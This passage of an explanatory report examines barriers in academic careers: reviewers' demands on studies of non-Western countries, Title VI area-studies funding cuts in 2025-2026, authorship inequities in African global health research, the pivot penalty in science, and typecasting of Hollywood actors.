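The data also can't show why authors added the explanations. Reviewers may have insisted on them, authors may have expected reviewers to insist, or authors may have thought readers needed them. One sentence of justification counts the same as three pages, so the figures don't test the claim that work on other countries loses space it could have used for theory. One student did nearly all the coding. The sample contains only accepted papers, so it can't show whether papers on Japan or Ghana get rejected more often.

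Igarashi experienced this pressure after submitting, with a co-author, a paper on hiring discrimination in Japan to a top sociology journal. The paper tested a general mechanism, employers' dislike of certain groups. A reviewer accepted that discrimination might be fairly universal, but asked how Japan's labour shortages and its history with China affected the results. These are sensible questions about Chinese workers in Japan, but whether they were fair depends on whether the same reviewer would have asked an American author about labour shortages and the history between the United States and Mexico.

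Requests like this can turn a test of a general mechanism into a paper about Japan, which researchers who work on other countries have less reason to cite. The Australian sociologist Raewyn Connell, whom Igarashi quotes, made a similar point about theories in 2006. Social scientists outside the wealthy centres, she wrote, "cannot universalize a locally generated perspective because its specificity is immediately obvious". People attach a regional name to it, as in "Latin American dependency theory", the idea that poor countries stay poor because of how they are tied to rich ones, and then ask how far it applies elsewhere. She found that readers seldom ask this about the work of the French sociologist Pierre Bourdieu or the American James Coleman.

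Titles follow the same pattern. Igarashi cites research by Castro Torres and Alburez-Gutierrez (2022) and others that found studies of North America and Western Europe less likely to name the place they studied. A paper called "Trust in diverse neighbourhoods" is probably about the United States or Britain, while a paper on Ghana is more likely to have "Evidence from Ghana" in its title. The label itself does harm, according to a psychology journal article by Kahalon, Klein and colleagues (2022), *Mentioning the Sample's Country in the Article's Title Leads to Bias in Research Evaluation*.

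If readers do mark down papers that name a country in the title, and authors who study poorer countries name them more often, those authors are at a disadvantage even when no reader is biased against a country such as Ghana. The penalty is for the topic, but it affects Ghanaians most because they are more likely to study Ghana. Authors can't easily avoid it by cutting the country from the title, since the reviewers who want more context may ask them to restore it.

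Some evidence suggests that such work reaches readers but influences them less. Igarashi, Tóth and colleagues (2023) found that papers in communication science by scholars from places such as Eastern Europe got about as many views as papers by Americans and Western Europeans, but fewer citations. The study compared authors by where they work, so it can't separate a penalty on the topic from one on the person. Differences in quality could also explain the gap, since readers can open a paper and decide that it isn't worth citing.

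Igarashi proposes asking for a detailed account of the setting only when the place is essential to the argument, such as in a study of a country chosen because a theory ought to fail there, but not in a routine test of a general idea. In other cases, reviewers would accept the same brief description of Japan as of Ohio. In support, Igarashi cites experiments run in several countries, on subjects such as attitudes to asylum seekers, in which the effects varied little from place to place. If that holds more widely, readers learn less from the name of the country than they assume.

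Other sociologists, such as Julian Go, would instead treat all findings as local, including American ones. Igarashi admits that easing the demands on everyone could strengthen the dominance of American and European theory, because scholars elsewhere would have less reason to challenge it. Igarashi's remedy is still attractive for a researcher's career, because it lets someone who works on Japan claim to have learned something about discrimination, and a department hiring in that subject can then consider them.

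### Scholars who stayed in the region

Many scholars who study their own region never move to the United States. In *Impact on Society versus Impact on Knowledge* (2015), Mu and Pereyra-Rojas asked why scholars in Latin America take so little part in Latin American studies. Only 1.7% of the publications about the region in the Social Science Citation Index, a database of journals, came from Latin America. Over ten years, scholars outside the region wrote 86% of the content of the field's two main journals, one in the United States and the other in Britain. Scholars inside and outside the region wrote another 4% together, which leaves about a tenth by scholars in the region without outside partners.

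In 2011, researchers interviewed 30 scholars, half working in Argentina, Brazil, Chile or Mexico and half in the United States or Britain. Some of their answers were very different.

| | Based in Latin America | Based in the US or UK |
|---|---|---|
| See themselves as agents of political or social change | 87% | 33% |
| See themselves as experts who produce knowledge | 27% | 87% |
| Research topics tied to what funders need | 100% | 0% |
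| Do mainly applied research | 87% | 40% |
| Favour Latin American journals | 93% | 67% |
| Favour US or UK journals | 20% | 87% |

Every scholar in Latin America came to the field through political events in their own life. As a teenager, one watched soldiers search his family's home and interrogate his mother. Another went to prison after the coup in Chile. Of the 11 scholars in the US and UK who explained how they started, 8 credited a teacher or other role model.

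These motives help to explain the publication figures. Someone who wants to change housing policy in Brazil has good reason to publish quickly in a Brazilian journal. Much of that work won't appear in a citation index that covers mostly English-language journals, so the 1.7% partly measures where people publish and understates how much they know. But the scholars in Latin America also said they were rarely free to choose their subjects, because the governments and other organisations paying for the research largely decided them. Funders were therefore channelling the research of people who had never left home.

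The sample suggests that where the scholars worked mattered more than where they were born. Of the 30, 21 were born in Latin America but only 15 worked there, so at least 6 of the 15 in the US and UK were émigrés. All 15 scholars in the US and UK reported that they could choose their own topics. The émigrés seem to have had the same freedom as their American and British colleagues, and more than Latin Americans who worked in the region.

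The sample is too small to settle this. Mu and Pereyra-Rojas found their interviewees through professional contacts and their recommendations, and Latin Americans who win posts abroad may differ from those who stay. Pereyra-Rojas also worked for the Latin American Studies Association, which publishes one of the two journals. Still, differences in how researchers are paid could explain the pattern. A US university pays a professor's salary whatever the topic, whereas a researcher who depends on commissioned projects has to study what the client wants.

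Scholars at home can also face dangers that visitors mostly avoid. Anderson recalls that an Egyptian court convicted Saad Eddin Ibrahim, the country's most prominent sociologist, of tarnishing Egypt's image with his research. He went to prison before clearing his name in a long legal fight. In the mid-1990s, Russian scholars faced treason charges over internationally supported surveys on pollution, and in 2002 China imprisoned several historians over research on subjects such as relations with North Korea. For an American who asks the same questions, the more common risk is losing a visa. Such cases give scholars a reason to study their country from abroad, or to choose a safer topic at home.

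### Regional work that became general theory

Defenders of area expertise can point to scholars whose work on one region changed what their whole discipline thought. Gerschenkron, for example, argued in *Economic Backwardness in Historical Perspective* (1962) that the further behind a country is when it begins to industrialise, the more it needs some institution to make up for what it lacks. Britain had private capital to build factories. Germany started later and relied on large banks, and Russia, later still, relied on the state. Economists have since applied the idea to countries he never studied.

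Juan Linz, who grew up in Spain and taught at Columbia and Yale, did something similar for political science. In 1964 he described Franco's Spain as an authoritarian regime, a type separate from the democracies and totalitarian states into which many scholars then sorted governments. Franco's government tolerated some independent groups, had no elaborate ideology and preferred its citizens to stay out of politics. Political scientists went on to use Linz's category around the world. Guillermo O'Donnell, an Argentine, noticed that Argentina and Brazil had fallen under military rule after they industrialised, though a popular theory held that economic development led to democracy. His account of these "bureaucratic-authoritarian" governments also spread beyond South America.

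In both cases, the theory fit the scholar's own country poorly, and someone who knew the country well could see why. This is a stronger defence of regional expertise than the claim that local knowledge is valuable in itself, because it explains how the knowledge improves a theory. Insiders and outsiders have both improved theories this way, as Merton would have expected. Benedict Anderson, who wrote *Imagined Communities* (1983), an influential book on nationalism, was an Irish citizen who had specialised in Indonesia.

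These careers also complicate the evidence on titles. Linz's essay had Spain in its title, and the subtitle of O'Donnell's 1973 book mentioned studies in South American politics. Both ideas still spread beyond the places named. But Linz and O'Donnell both spent years at US universities, and their concepts had names without a region in them, unlike dependency theory as Connell describes it. It is hard to tell from successful careers alone whether either of these helped, because many scholars may have had equally good ideas about their own country but found no audience, and nobody writes about them.

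Governments tend to value area expertise for a different reason, its use in national security. In *How Trump's Pocket Rescissions Could Affect Higher Ed*, Blake (2026) reports that university groups say Title VI programmes trained speakers of Urdu and Farsi when US intelligence agencies needed them after the attacks of 11 September 2001, and have helped the country respond to Russia's war in Ukraine. This argument has sustained funding for small languages for decades, but it also means that scholars' jobs depend on the government continuing to want what they know.

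### The cancellations of 2025 and 2026

In spring 2025, the Department of Education disbanded the office that ran Title VI. In September it sent all 228 grant holders the same notice, saying that their work was "inconsistent with the Administration's priorities" and did not advance American interests or values. According to Magdó, the notice cited no failure by any of them. The department moved the year's money, about $85 million, to historically Black colleges and tribal institutions. At least 80 centres and programmes asked it to reconsider, and it turned them all down with identical letters.

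The cancellation ended more than $30 million in fellowships for about 1,900 students. One was Louis Marinelli, who studied Russian at Indiana University. Education Week's *Trump, Bucking Congress Yet Again, Cancels $100 Million for Education* (2026) reports that his fellowship would have covered a year's tuition and health insurance, plus $20,000 for living costs. A few weeks into term, he learned that he had lost it. The university later found money for the spring, but he borrowed to pay for the autumn.

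Staff whose jobs existed only because of the region were especially exposed to the cuts. Magdó, who sits on the board of the grant holders' council, reports that some universities froze or ended posts for non-tenure-track teachers of less common languages. Some administrators who ran fellowships and public programmes received layoff notices. A tenured historian of Ukraine would normally keep their job when a grant ends because it belongs to the history department, but the person who teaches that historian's students Ukrainian may lose theirs. The dispute of the 1990s had made it harder for area specialists to get posts in a discipline, and the cuts made those posts much more valuable.

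The University of North Carolina at Chapel Hill planned to close its six area studies centres but revised the decision after receiving more than 400 pages of letters supporting them.

Congress restored the money for 2026, but the administration changed what it was for. The Department of Education had by then brought in the State Department to help run the programmes. According to the *Washington Update* of NAICU, an association of private colleges, the two departments offered $70 million for new centres "aligned with areas of national need", in place of the usual competition. Universities had 25 days to apply for about 50 grants. The departments held no competition for the language fellowships.

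On 25 September 2026, the White House announced that it was cancelling $70 million of the money, which was due to expire five days later. It used a "pocket rescission", in which a president asks Congress to withdraw funds so late in the year that they lapse before it can vote. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal spending for Congress, considers the tactic illegal. According to Higher Ed Dive's *Trump targets $70M for international scholars in $810M funding clawback*, the White House called the programmes "woke international education" and described them as a way to bring in foreign students and faculty. The language fellowships, however, had always excluded students on visas.

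The courts may not settle the matter soon. According to CBS News' *Trump cancels nearly $1 billion in spending approved by Congress*, the Supreme Court let the administration cancel billions in foreign aid in the same way in 2025, citing the president's power over foreign relations, but did not finally rule on the tactic. That reasoning fits grants to universities in Indiana or Wisconsin less well, though the State Department's new role might help the government argue that it applies.

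The president's budget request and the House bill for 2027 both give the programmes nothing, according to the *FY 2027 House LHHS Appropriations Analysis* (2026) by COSSA, an association that lobbies for the social sciences. Some universities are already planning for less federal money. Magdó reports that the Big Ten Academic Alliance, a group of large, mostly Midwestern universities, is setting up a Central Asian studies consortium to strengthen doctoral education. It builds on language teaching that several members already coordinate.

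## Did global health research give African scientists lasting careers?

The scholars Mu and Pereyra-Rojas interviewed in Latin America mostly studied what their funders wanted. Many African health scientists are in a similar position, except that their funders are usually in Europe or North America. Much global health research consists of rich-country universities studying diseases in poorer countries, and these universities need partners who can recruit patients in Kisumu or collect blood samples in Freetown. Local doctors can get their first research posts this way, but far fewer go on to decide what to study. The most encouraging evidence comes from programmes that trained people for years before sending them home.

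### Publishing on Ebola

The 2014 Ebola epidemic killed more than 11,000 people, nearly all of them in Guinea, Liberia and Sierra Leone. It also drew foreign scientists to these countries, which had very little research money of their own. In *Crisis and the Trajectory of Science*, Fry (2023) examined how this affected researchers already working there. She matched them with similar researchers elsewhere and compared how the two groups' publications changed. For example, if researchers in the affected countries went from 1 paper a year to 1.5 while their matches went from 1 to 1.2, the estimated effect of the epidemic would be 0.3 papers a year. This assumes that the two groups' output would otherwise have changed by the same amount.

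Researchers with relevant experience published more after the Ebola epidemic. J-PAL, a network of economists who study poverty, describes this experience as earlier research on infectious diseases. The increase came from Ebola papers they wrote with scientists from high-income countries. Researchers without such experience published less, so the number of papers on other subjects fell. A maternal health researcher in Monrovia, for example, may have lost access to patients, or to foreign partners who had turned to Ebola, but publication counts can't show which. The epidemic mostly benefited people who were already close to the topic and brought in few newcomers.

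If Ebola papers had helped these researchers' careers beyond Ebola, the researchers should later have published more on other diseases, or more research led by Africans. Fry found no long-run increase in either. These are reasonable measures of mobility, but they don't count a researcher who used an Ebola paper to get a permanent lectureship or a job at the health ministry. The three countries also have few publishing scientists, so Fry could have missed a small effect.

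In *A comment on "Crisis and the Trajectory of Science"*, Baktash, Hartmann and colleagues (2026) reran Fry's analysis with the original data and code and got exactly the same main results. The findings also held when they changed the regression model, the sample and the matching. But researchers in Sierra Leone accounted for most of the effect.

That weakens the general conclusion more than the word "robust" suggests. If all three countries had shown the same pattern, the epidemic would be the obvious explanation. With only one, the cause could be something particular to Sierra Leone. For example, American researchers had worked on Lassa fever at the hospital in Kenema for years before the epidemic, so some Sierra Leoneans may have had the right experience and contacts when Ebola arrived. Adding more Sierra Leonean researchers to the sample wouldn't settle this, because they all lived through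 the same epidemic under the same government.

If the replication is right that researchers in Guinea and Liberia gained little from the epidemic, they had little to carry over to other topics. That leaves only Sierra Leone as evidence on whether a burst of foreign collaboration leads to anything later. It seems not to have done so there, but that is only one case.

Most Ebola research had no African author in a leading role, at least partly because so few authors worked in Africa. *Evaluation of the scientific impact of the Ebola epidemic* (2018) reviewed 460 articles from the epidemic and found that 13.4% of their authors were at African institutions.

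### First, middle and last authors

In medicine, a paper's first author has usually done most of the work, and the last is the senior author. Those in between have mostly had smaller parts, such as recruiting patients or processing samples. *Stuck in the middle* (Hedt-Gauthier, Jeufack and colleagues, 2019) counted authors on 7,100 papers about health in sub-Saharan Africa from 2014 to 2016.

Overall, 54.0% of the 43,429 authors and 52.9% of the first authors were based in the country their paper was about, so local researchers were first authors about in proportion to their share of all authors. On papers with collaborators from top US universities, local researchers made up 41.3% of all authors but only 23.0% of first authors. Local researchers were best represented when the collaborators came from another African country. No author was local on 13.5% of all papers.

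A low share of first authors can be fair, since the American team may have had the idea, raised the money and done the analysis. But a researcher who is always fifth of nine authors still has little evidence to show funders that they can lead a project.

The count is based on where authors work, so an American who works in Nairobi counts as Kenyan. In the main analysis, someone with posts at both a Ugandan and a US university counts as American, which may remove some of the most successful African scientists from the African total. Hedt-Gauthier and colleagues also ran the analysis with such people counted as African.

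Later counts are on narrower subjects. *Imbalances in authorship, geographic and institutional contexts, and funding sources* covers 45 articles from 2012 to 2022 on gender and sexual and reproductive health in Africa. Researchers based in Africa were first authors on 33% of them and last authors on 43%, and two-thirds of these African authors were in South Africa. In a sample this small, two or three papers would noticeably change the percentages. *Cancer research across Africa* includes 5,303 papers with international collaborators. Researchers based in sub-Saharan Africa were more often first authors (42%) than last authors (30%), as one would expect if African researchers write up the studies while foreign professors lead them.

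Co-authorship with African institutions also varies by the partner's region. Among the studies reviewed in *Climate change and health in the Sahel*, 63% of those with a European first author had a co-author from an African institution, compared with 12% of those with a North American first author. African researchers were first authors on 26% of all the studies.

Funding also seems to affect who gets first or last authorship. *Global health collaborative research*, a commentary on authorship, cites a review of 1,593 articles on randomised trials. Researchers from low- and middle-income countries were least often first or last authors when rich countries paid for the trial, and most often when poorer countries did. Some of this difference arises because national research councils normally fund their own country's scientists. Still, the pattern fits South Africa's strong showing, since half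 of the ten South African first authors in the count on gender and reproductive health worked at the country's own Medical Research Council.

### Samples in exchange for money

*In/dependent Collaborations* (Okwaro and Geissler, 2015) helps explain how someone can work on international projects for a decade and stay in the middle of the author list. Okwaro, an anthropologist, spent five months at an HIV laboratory in an East African university and interviewed 20 of its staff and 9 researchers from elsewhere. The laboratory opened in 2000 to test HIV vaccines and had grown from 3 staff to more than 56.

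Foreign projects paid all the department's salaries. It had the largest budget of any department in the university, yet only the director and deputy director held permanent university posts. Nearly everyone else was on a one-year contract without a pension, though the pay was fairly good. One of the leading scientists, who managed trials, had been on such contracts for more than 11 years. Someone in that position has to work on whatever project is hiring, and has little time to develop an idea that might win a grant two years later.

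The division of labour also determines who analyses the data. A scientist who had left to found another unit described the exchange as "they give me the money and I get them the samples." Partners who ship blood samples home can analyse them there and base the paper on that analysis. The laboratory's own scientists said this had become rare and they could now do all kinds of analysis themselves. Two former colleagues disagreed, and one said that researchers treat samples "like gold".

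A good laboratory doesn't guarantee independence either. If one foreign partner has paid for the equipment and keeps it certified, other scientists may have to ask that partner for access. Okwaro and Geissler concluded that the usual view, that local equipment brings freedom, may need rethinking.

Foreign partners often set the agenda too. One of the scientists described recruiting volunteers at high risk of HIV, as the study plan required. The partners expected some of them to become infected within six months. When that didn't happen, they decided the laboratory had recruited the wrong people and ended the study. In other cases, partners designed a whole project and then appointed a "local principal investigator". That title normally goes to the scientist who leads a study, so a CV that lists it several times may reflect seniority or only a funder's wish for an African name on the form.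 Mobility research that relies on CVs would count both as success.

The laboratory's managers took on more partners so that they would depend less on any one. They moved from HIV vaccines into other infections, heart disease, cancer and diabetes, and during the fieldwork they were negotiating with a psychiatrist. They also kept a pool of people in the nearby settlement who had been screened for HIV and were willing to join a trial, so that new studies could start quickly. Okwaro and Geissler noted that some of the new topics were beyond the scientists' expertise. Many of these researchers were doing the same job for different clients, so a simple count of topics would overstate their mobility.

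Senior staff described the partnerships as equal, while junior staff were much more critical. Senior staff may have been right that conditions had improved, but they were better paid, went to conferences and were named as authors on papers. They also had to keep funders happy, so their praise is less informative. Okwaro's position may have affected what people told him, because he had studied at the university but worked for a British institution with money from the Wellcome Trust, a large British funder of African medical research.

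This evidence comes from one laboratory, and the fieldwork is more than a decade old, but a research unit in Lambaréné, Gabon, had a similar division of labour. *Patterns of biomedical science production in a sub-Saharan research center* (Agnandji, Tsassa and colleagues, 2012) describes how local scientists on foreign-led projects there collected data while Western partners handled the design, finances and quality checks. The unit also ran academic studies started by its own staff, so the same people could be field workers on one project and lead another.

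Most of these scientists would not have been better off without the foreign projects. One researcher outside the HIV laboratory told Okwaro that without donors he "would come to the lab, read the newspapers and go back home". For these scientists, as for the 40 speakers in the invented field who had no other way in, the fair comparison is between a narrow career and no research career.

### Trainees who went home

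Some scientists did go from local partner to leader, though success stories can't show how many others tried. The HIV laboratory's director was a postdoctoral researcher abroad when the host university developed a vaccine candidate and needed a group to test it in people. The director asked to be trained, spent two years setting up a laboratory at home with colleagues, and ran the first human trials there in 2002.

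There is better data on an NIH training programme that, from 1988, gave American universities about $500,000 a year each to train researchers from countries with severe AIDS epidemics. Fry and Ganguli (2023), in *Return on Returns*, traced 426 Africans who did long-term training in the United States up to 2014 and found that 244 had returned home and were still publishing. The other 182 may also have had successful careers. Some may have stayed abroad, and others went into government or international organisations, where publishing isn't part of the job. A 2002 NIH survey found that over 80% of trainees returned home.

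The 244 who returned published about six papers each in their first five years back. That is a good record, but it doesn't show what the training added, because the programme chose people partly for their potential and Fry and Ganguli had no similar untrained group to compare them with. The programme also steered people towards their region through formal agreements, visa rules and money for those who returned.

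Fry and Ganguli instead measured what happened to the returnees' colleagues. They studied 2,519 scientists who had worked on HIV or other diseases common in poor countries, such as malaria, at institutions that a trainee returned to. The first control group was 33,016 scientists in the same field at African institutions without a returnee, and the second was 2,981 scientists at the returnees' institutions who worked on other subjects, such as nutrition. Fry and Ganguli compared the colleagues only with members of the first group who had similar career lengths and had published similar numbers of papers in each of the previous five years. They didn't match the second group this way, and its members had published less before the trainee returned.

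| Yearly outcome for colleagues after a trainee returned | Compared with same field, other institutions | Compared with other fields, same institution |
|---|---|---|
| Publications | +5% | +15% |
| Publications with foreign co-authors | +9% | +15% |
| HIV publications | +9% | +11% |
| Publications on other subjects | no clear change | +7% |
| Chance of a last-authored paper | no clear change | +1.3 points |
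| Chance of winning an NIH grant | +0.15 points | +0.14 points |

The comparison within a field is more convincing than the one within a university. Foreign spending on HIV in Africa rose greatly over this period, which would have helped HIV researchers pull ahead of nutrition researchers at the same university whether or not a trainee came home. Scientists in the same field elsewhere also benefited from that money, so comparing with them removes much of its effect. In that comparison, returned trainees' colleagues wrote more papers with foreigners and more on HIV, but no more on other subjects or as last author. Fry had found much the same after the Ebola epidemic.

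Grants are the exception. The increase of 0.15 percentage points is large relative to the baseline of about one scientist in a thousand winning an NIH grant in a given year. Among 2,519 colleagues, it comes to about four more grant winners a year. Fry and Ganguli counted only people who led or jointly led the grant. If being named a leader is more than a formality, this is stronger evidence of independence than another middle authorship.

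Returnees seem to have helped their colleagues mainly by introducing them to scientists abroad. Only about 1% of colleagues wrote a paper with the returnee, so most of their new foreign co-authors must have come through the returnee's contacts. For *Bridging the Gap* (2022), an earlier study of the same programme, Fry visited more than 15 departments in seven African countries. She argued that such introductions matter most to people with no connections of their own. Shidler College of Business (2022), where she teaches, reported that colleagues with no earlier links to American researchers gained most. The benefit may depend on who returns and where. In *Migration and Global Network Formation*, Fry and Furman (2025) found that women returnees linked their colleagues to scientists abroad mainly in places with high gender parity.

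About 70% of the 244 returnees went to Kenya, Uganda or Zambia, and none went to Guinea, Liberia or Sierra Leone. By the time Ebola reached those last three countries, the programme had been sending returnees elsewhere for 25 years. The Fogarty International Center, the part of NIH that ran the programme, put US spending on the Ebola response at $2.37 billion. Daniel Bausch, one of the researchers involved, argued that spending millions earlier to build up local science could have limited the epidemic. The centre later paid for training in the three Ebola-hit countries, in subjects such as epidemiology, clinical trials and modelling how diseases spread.

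### African-led centres

Training individual scientists helps less if they have nowhere at home to do research. Christian Happi was a postdoctoral fellow and then a research scientist at Harvard before he moved to Redeemer's University in Nigeria, where, according to PBS, he directs a genomics centre funded by the World Bank. He has worked on malaria, Lassa fever and Ebola, switching diseases several times while continuing to study infectious disease in the region. He also trains younger African scientists and now decides what other people work on.

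*Equity in international health research collaborations in Africa* (Munung, Mayosi and de Vries, 2017) reports interviews with 17 researchers from other genomics projects in Africa. All of them said that foreign-funded projects had been critical in building the continent's capacity for genomics research and had let them work with other scientists. However, the interviewees had all stayed in the field, and the interviews recorded their opinions, not what later happened to their careers.

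Leadership is also uneven between countries. In HIV research between 2010 and 2017, South Africa led 41% of its collaborations within the continent, according to *HIV/AIDS research in Africa and the Middle East*. Uganda came second with 14%. South Africa has older universities and far more public research money than most of the continent, so its scientists had a base at home before the foreign projects arrived. A South African scientist's success in leading an HIV trial is therefore weak evidence that the same project would have helped a Liberian scientist become a leader.

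### Losing American money

Much of this depends on American funding. Park reported in *Funding Research in Africa* that between 2010 and the Ebola epidemic, NIH gave about $300 million in grants to researchers in 17 of Africa's 54 countries, including about $200 million to South Africa. Scientists in the other 37 countries had no direct NIH grants to lose, although many worked on projects funded by grants to American universities.

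The Trump administration has cut both kinds of funding since 2025. On 1 May that year, NIH announced that it would stop issuing or renewing grants that included subawards to foreign institutions until it had a new system for tracking the money. A subaward is the part of a grant that, for example, a university in Baltimore passes on to its partner in Kampala. Cuts to foreign aid had already stopped the money for BRILLIANT, a consortium led by the South African Medical Research Council that was preparing to test HIV vaccines in several countries. It had about $45 million from the US Agency for International Development, which the administration then closed. Like the cuts to US grants on health disparities, these decisions affected many researchers in one field at the same time.

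Publications take years to appear, so studies like Fry's can't yet measure what the cuts did to careers, but the HIV laboratory's payroll gives some idea of who is most exposed. If its foreign projects ended, the director and deputy would keep their modest university salaries, while almost all the other staff would lose their jobs when their contracts ran out. The laboratory's habit of finding several partners and its work on diabetes and cancer would give it some protection, but only if those partners didn't also depend on American money.

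NIH planned to pay foreign partners through separate awards linked to the main grant, which could help some African scientists in the longer run. A researcher in Kampala could have a direct record with the funder instead of appearing only in an American university's accounts. Whether that brings any more say over the research depends on who writes the proposal, and the award would still end when the American grant does.

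## Can a researcher known for one topic move to another?

The HIV laboratory in East Africa took on diabetes and cancer to depend less on any one partner, although some of these topics lay outside its scientists' expertise. Anyone who leaves a niche faces a similar trade-off, because a new topic can free a researcher from one funder or reputation but also puts them in competition with people who have worked on it for years. Citation data from across science suggest that such moves usually put researchers at a disadvantage, and that this disadvantage has grown. Studies of film actors and company managers help explain why the work that gets someone a first job can later make it hard to move to a different kind of work.

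### The pivot penalty

Hill, Yin and colleagues (2025) measured the penalty for changing topic in *The pivot penalty in research*, a study in Nature of millions of papers and patents. For each paper, they compared the proportion of references to each journal with the proportions in the author's earlier papers. The size of the change is one minus the cosine similarity of the two sets of proportions, a measure of how closely they match. It ranges from 0 for a paper that cites journals in the same proportions as before to 1 for a paper that cites none of the old journals.

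Suppose 80% of a researcher's past references come from a language technology conference and 20% from a machine learning conference, and their new paper reverses those shares. Multiplying the matching shares and adding the results gives 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.32. Each list of shares has a length of √(0.8² + 0.2²), so the product of the two lengths is 0.68. The similarity is 0.32 ÷ 0.68 = 0.47, and the distance is 1 − 0.47 = 0.53.

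The distance score depends on where a paper's references come from, which is only a rough guide to its topic. Someone who tests a model in Yoruba after years of testing models in Hausa, and cites the same conferences, scores zero. A historian of Ghana who keeps the same subject but starts using economists' methods could score close to 1.

Hill and colleagues found that about 7% of the papers closest to their authors' earlier work were among the 5% most cited in their field and year, compared with about 2% of those furthest from it. The gap has grown over the past five decades and appears in nearly every field, at all career stages and at different levels of funding. Papers further from their authors' earlier work are also less likely to be published.

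Researchers may change topic because their old work was going badly, in which case their next papers might have been weak anyway. To account for this, Hill and colleagues looked at unexpected events, such as the COVID-19 pandemic, which drew scientists from many fields to a new subject. They still found a substantial penalty for those who moved far from their earlier work. Similarly, Fry found that the Ebola epidemic mostly helped researchers who already had relevant experience.

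The penalty is an average and may differ for researchers leaving a niche tied to identity or region. Someone who leaves one of the little-cited topics on which Black and Latino authors are over-represented could lose citations through inexperience but gain some by moving to a better-cited subject, so the net effect could go either way. The study also counts citations to papers, so it can't show whether a researcher whose first few papers on a new topic drew few citations later led a group working on it.

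One explanation for the penalty is that established scientists leave behind expertise, contacts and a reputation when they move. *The Costs of Early-career Disciplinary Pivots* (2026) reports that applicants to doctoral programmes, who have little of any of these, were already at a disadvantage in admissions if they wanted to change discipline. Among those who enrolled, the ones who had changed discipline were less likely to graduate and no more likely to have exceptional success with publications or citations.

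If admissions committees had been turning away good candidates merely for coming from another discipline, the few who got in should have been stronger than their classmates. They graduated at a lower rate, which suggests that the committees' caution had some basis. But students who lack the usual undergraduate training may also drop out because the department doesn't help them catch up, and the lower graduation rate is consistent with either explanation.

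### Typecasting in Hollywood

Admissions committees and employers rarely have time to find out everything a candidate can do. *Robust Identities or Non-Entities?* (Zuckerman, Kim and colleagues, 2002) describes hiring as two stages, in which employers first decide whom to consider and then choose among those people. To get past the first stage, a candidate has to fit a category that employers recognise, and when ability is hard to judge, the best evidence is having done that kind of work before. Typecasting is the tendency to consider people only for the kind of work they have already done.

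Employers can't easily tell whether a newcomer who has done a little of everything is versatile or has failed at each thing in turn, so a narrow record is safer at the start. Someone who has lasted in the business has shown some ability, so employers are more willing to read a varied record as a sign of range. A narrow record at that stage suggests that the person can do only one thing.

Zuckerman and colleagues took this idea from Robert Faulkner's 1983 study of Hollywood composers and tested it on film actors. They first interviewed agents, actors and casting directors, who shortlist actors for a film's producers. Most agreed that typecasting helps beginners, and one agent compared it to a foot in the door. But actors grew bored with playing the same part, and a well-known actress thought it took great effort to escape typecasting. Many casting directors also admitted that typecasting kept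 actors out of other roles, and some thought the actors' complaints were fair. Casting directors would have little reason to say this if casting simply gave people the work they did best.

The team then used the Internet Movie Database to find everyone with a credited role in an English-language film between 1992 and 1994, about 32,000 people, and checked who worked again between 1995 and 1997. Most did not, and 80% had appeared in only one film in the first period.

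To measure how focused each actor was, a computer reassigned actors to roles at random 1,000 times. An actor's score for a genre is, roughly, the share of those random versions in which the actor had fewer roles in the genre than they actually had. An actor with two action films out of two scored 0.71. Samuel L. Jackson, with six out of twelve, scored higher because random assignment would rarely give one actor so many. The table compares actors with an average score and actors with a score of 0.9, with other features such as number of films, billing and box-office takings held at their averages.

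| Chance of film work in 1995–1997 | Average focus | Strong focus |
|---|---|---|
| Newcomers, any film | 16.4% | 21.3% |
| Veterans, any film | 38.4% | 33.5% |
| All actors, mostly action films | 5.3% | 22.7% |
| All actors, other work | 17.4% | 11.8% |
| Newcomers, mostly thrillers | 2.2% | 6.6% |
| Veterans, mostly thrillers | 8.0% | 13.9% |
| Veterans, other than thrillers | 42% | 36% |

The first two rows cover the genre in which each actor was most focused, the next two cover action films, and the rest cover thrillers. A strong focus raised newcomers' chance of working again by about 5 percentage points and lowered veterans' chance by about the same amount. Veterans were actors who had appeared in any film released before 1992, so the advantage reversed quite early in a career. For veterans in thrillers, focus raised the chance of more thrillers by about 6 points but lowered the chance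 of other work by about as much, so it didn't bring them more work overall.

The evidence that typecasting narrows careers is weaker than the evidence that it helps start them. Focusing on one genre raised actors' chance of more work in that genre in seven of the eight genres tested, but it reduced the chance of work outside the genre for actors as a whole in only two, action and comedy. Zuckerman and colleagues had records of the roles actors took but not of the offers they refused, and a veteran tired of thrillers may turn some down.

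In most genres, the advantage of specialising shrank with experience. It should have grown if specialists got more work because practice made them better. The team also found that working repeatedly with the same directors explained little of the results. Together, these findings suggest that employers preferred specialists among newcomers partly because they didn't know who was good, though they don't prove that employers misjudged anyone.

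### From film sets to universities

Zuckerman and colleagues say their theory applies when ability is hard to judge, credentials are weak, and the boundaries between categories are blurred enough that people could cross them. Science meets these conditions only partly. Researchers have doctorates and letters of recommendation, and a hiring committee can read their papers, so a good generalist has more ways to prove their ability than an unknown actor has.

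However, the article's examples include sociologists. Of 46 jobs in a December 2000 issue of the American Sociological Association's bulletin, 41 named a specialisation and 20 were open only to people in one or two fields. A sociologist known for interviews who applied for a post in statistical research would have to overcome the belief that few people are good at both. Scientists would also find it harder to present themselves differently to each employer, as actors sometimes can with different résumés, because their publications are public.

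The film data cover typecasting based on past work, but people in a niche tied to identity or region may also be typecast for who they are. One novice actress told Zuckerman and colleagues that, as a large Black woman, she would always play someone's mother, someone poor or the neighbour. They could not test for this kind of typecasting because the database didn't describe actors' appearance. *Resistance and resignation*, based on interviews with 38 British actors, describes an industry that offers most leading roles to White, middle-class men and largely restricts others to caricatures. Most of the actors who faced this found the roles offensive but accepted their "type" to keep working.

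The two kinds of typecasting can reinforce each other. The Ghanaian epidemiologist who gets a first post because a malaria trial runs in Ghana soon has a record of malaria work there, and later employers can offer more of the same without considering nationality. The film results suggest that such a clear label would help for the first few years. They don't show whether a label that employers assign because of someone's background wears off as easily as one the person chose.

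Long-term employment may not by itself prevent typecasting. *Typecasting and Generalism in Firm and Market* (Zuckerman, 2005) compared Hollywood's old studio system, which kept actors under contract, with the later system, in which actors find work film by film. Typecasting was about as restrictive in both. The studios had more reason to try actors in different roles because they employed them for years, but independent actors had more control over which parts they took, and the two effects seem to have cancelled out. Tenured professors have both a lasting employer and a free choice of topic, so they should be better placed to change topics than either group of actors was to change roles, at least when they can get funding.

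### Black executives in Chicago

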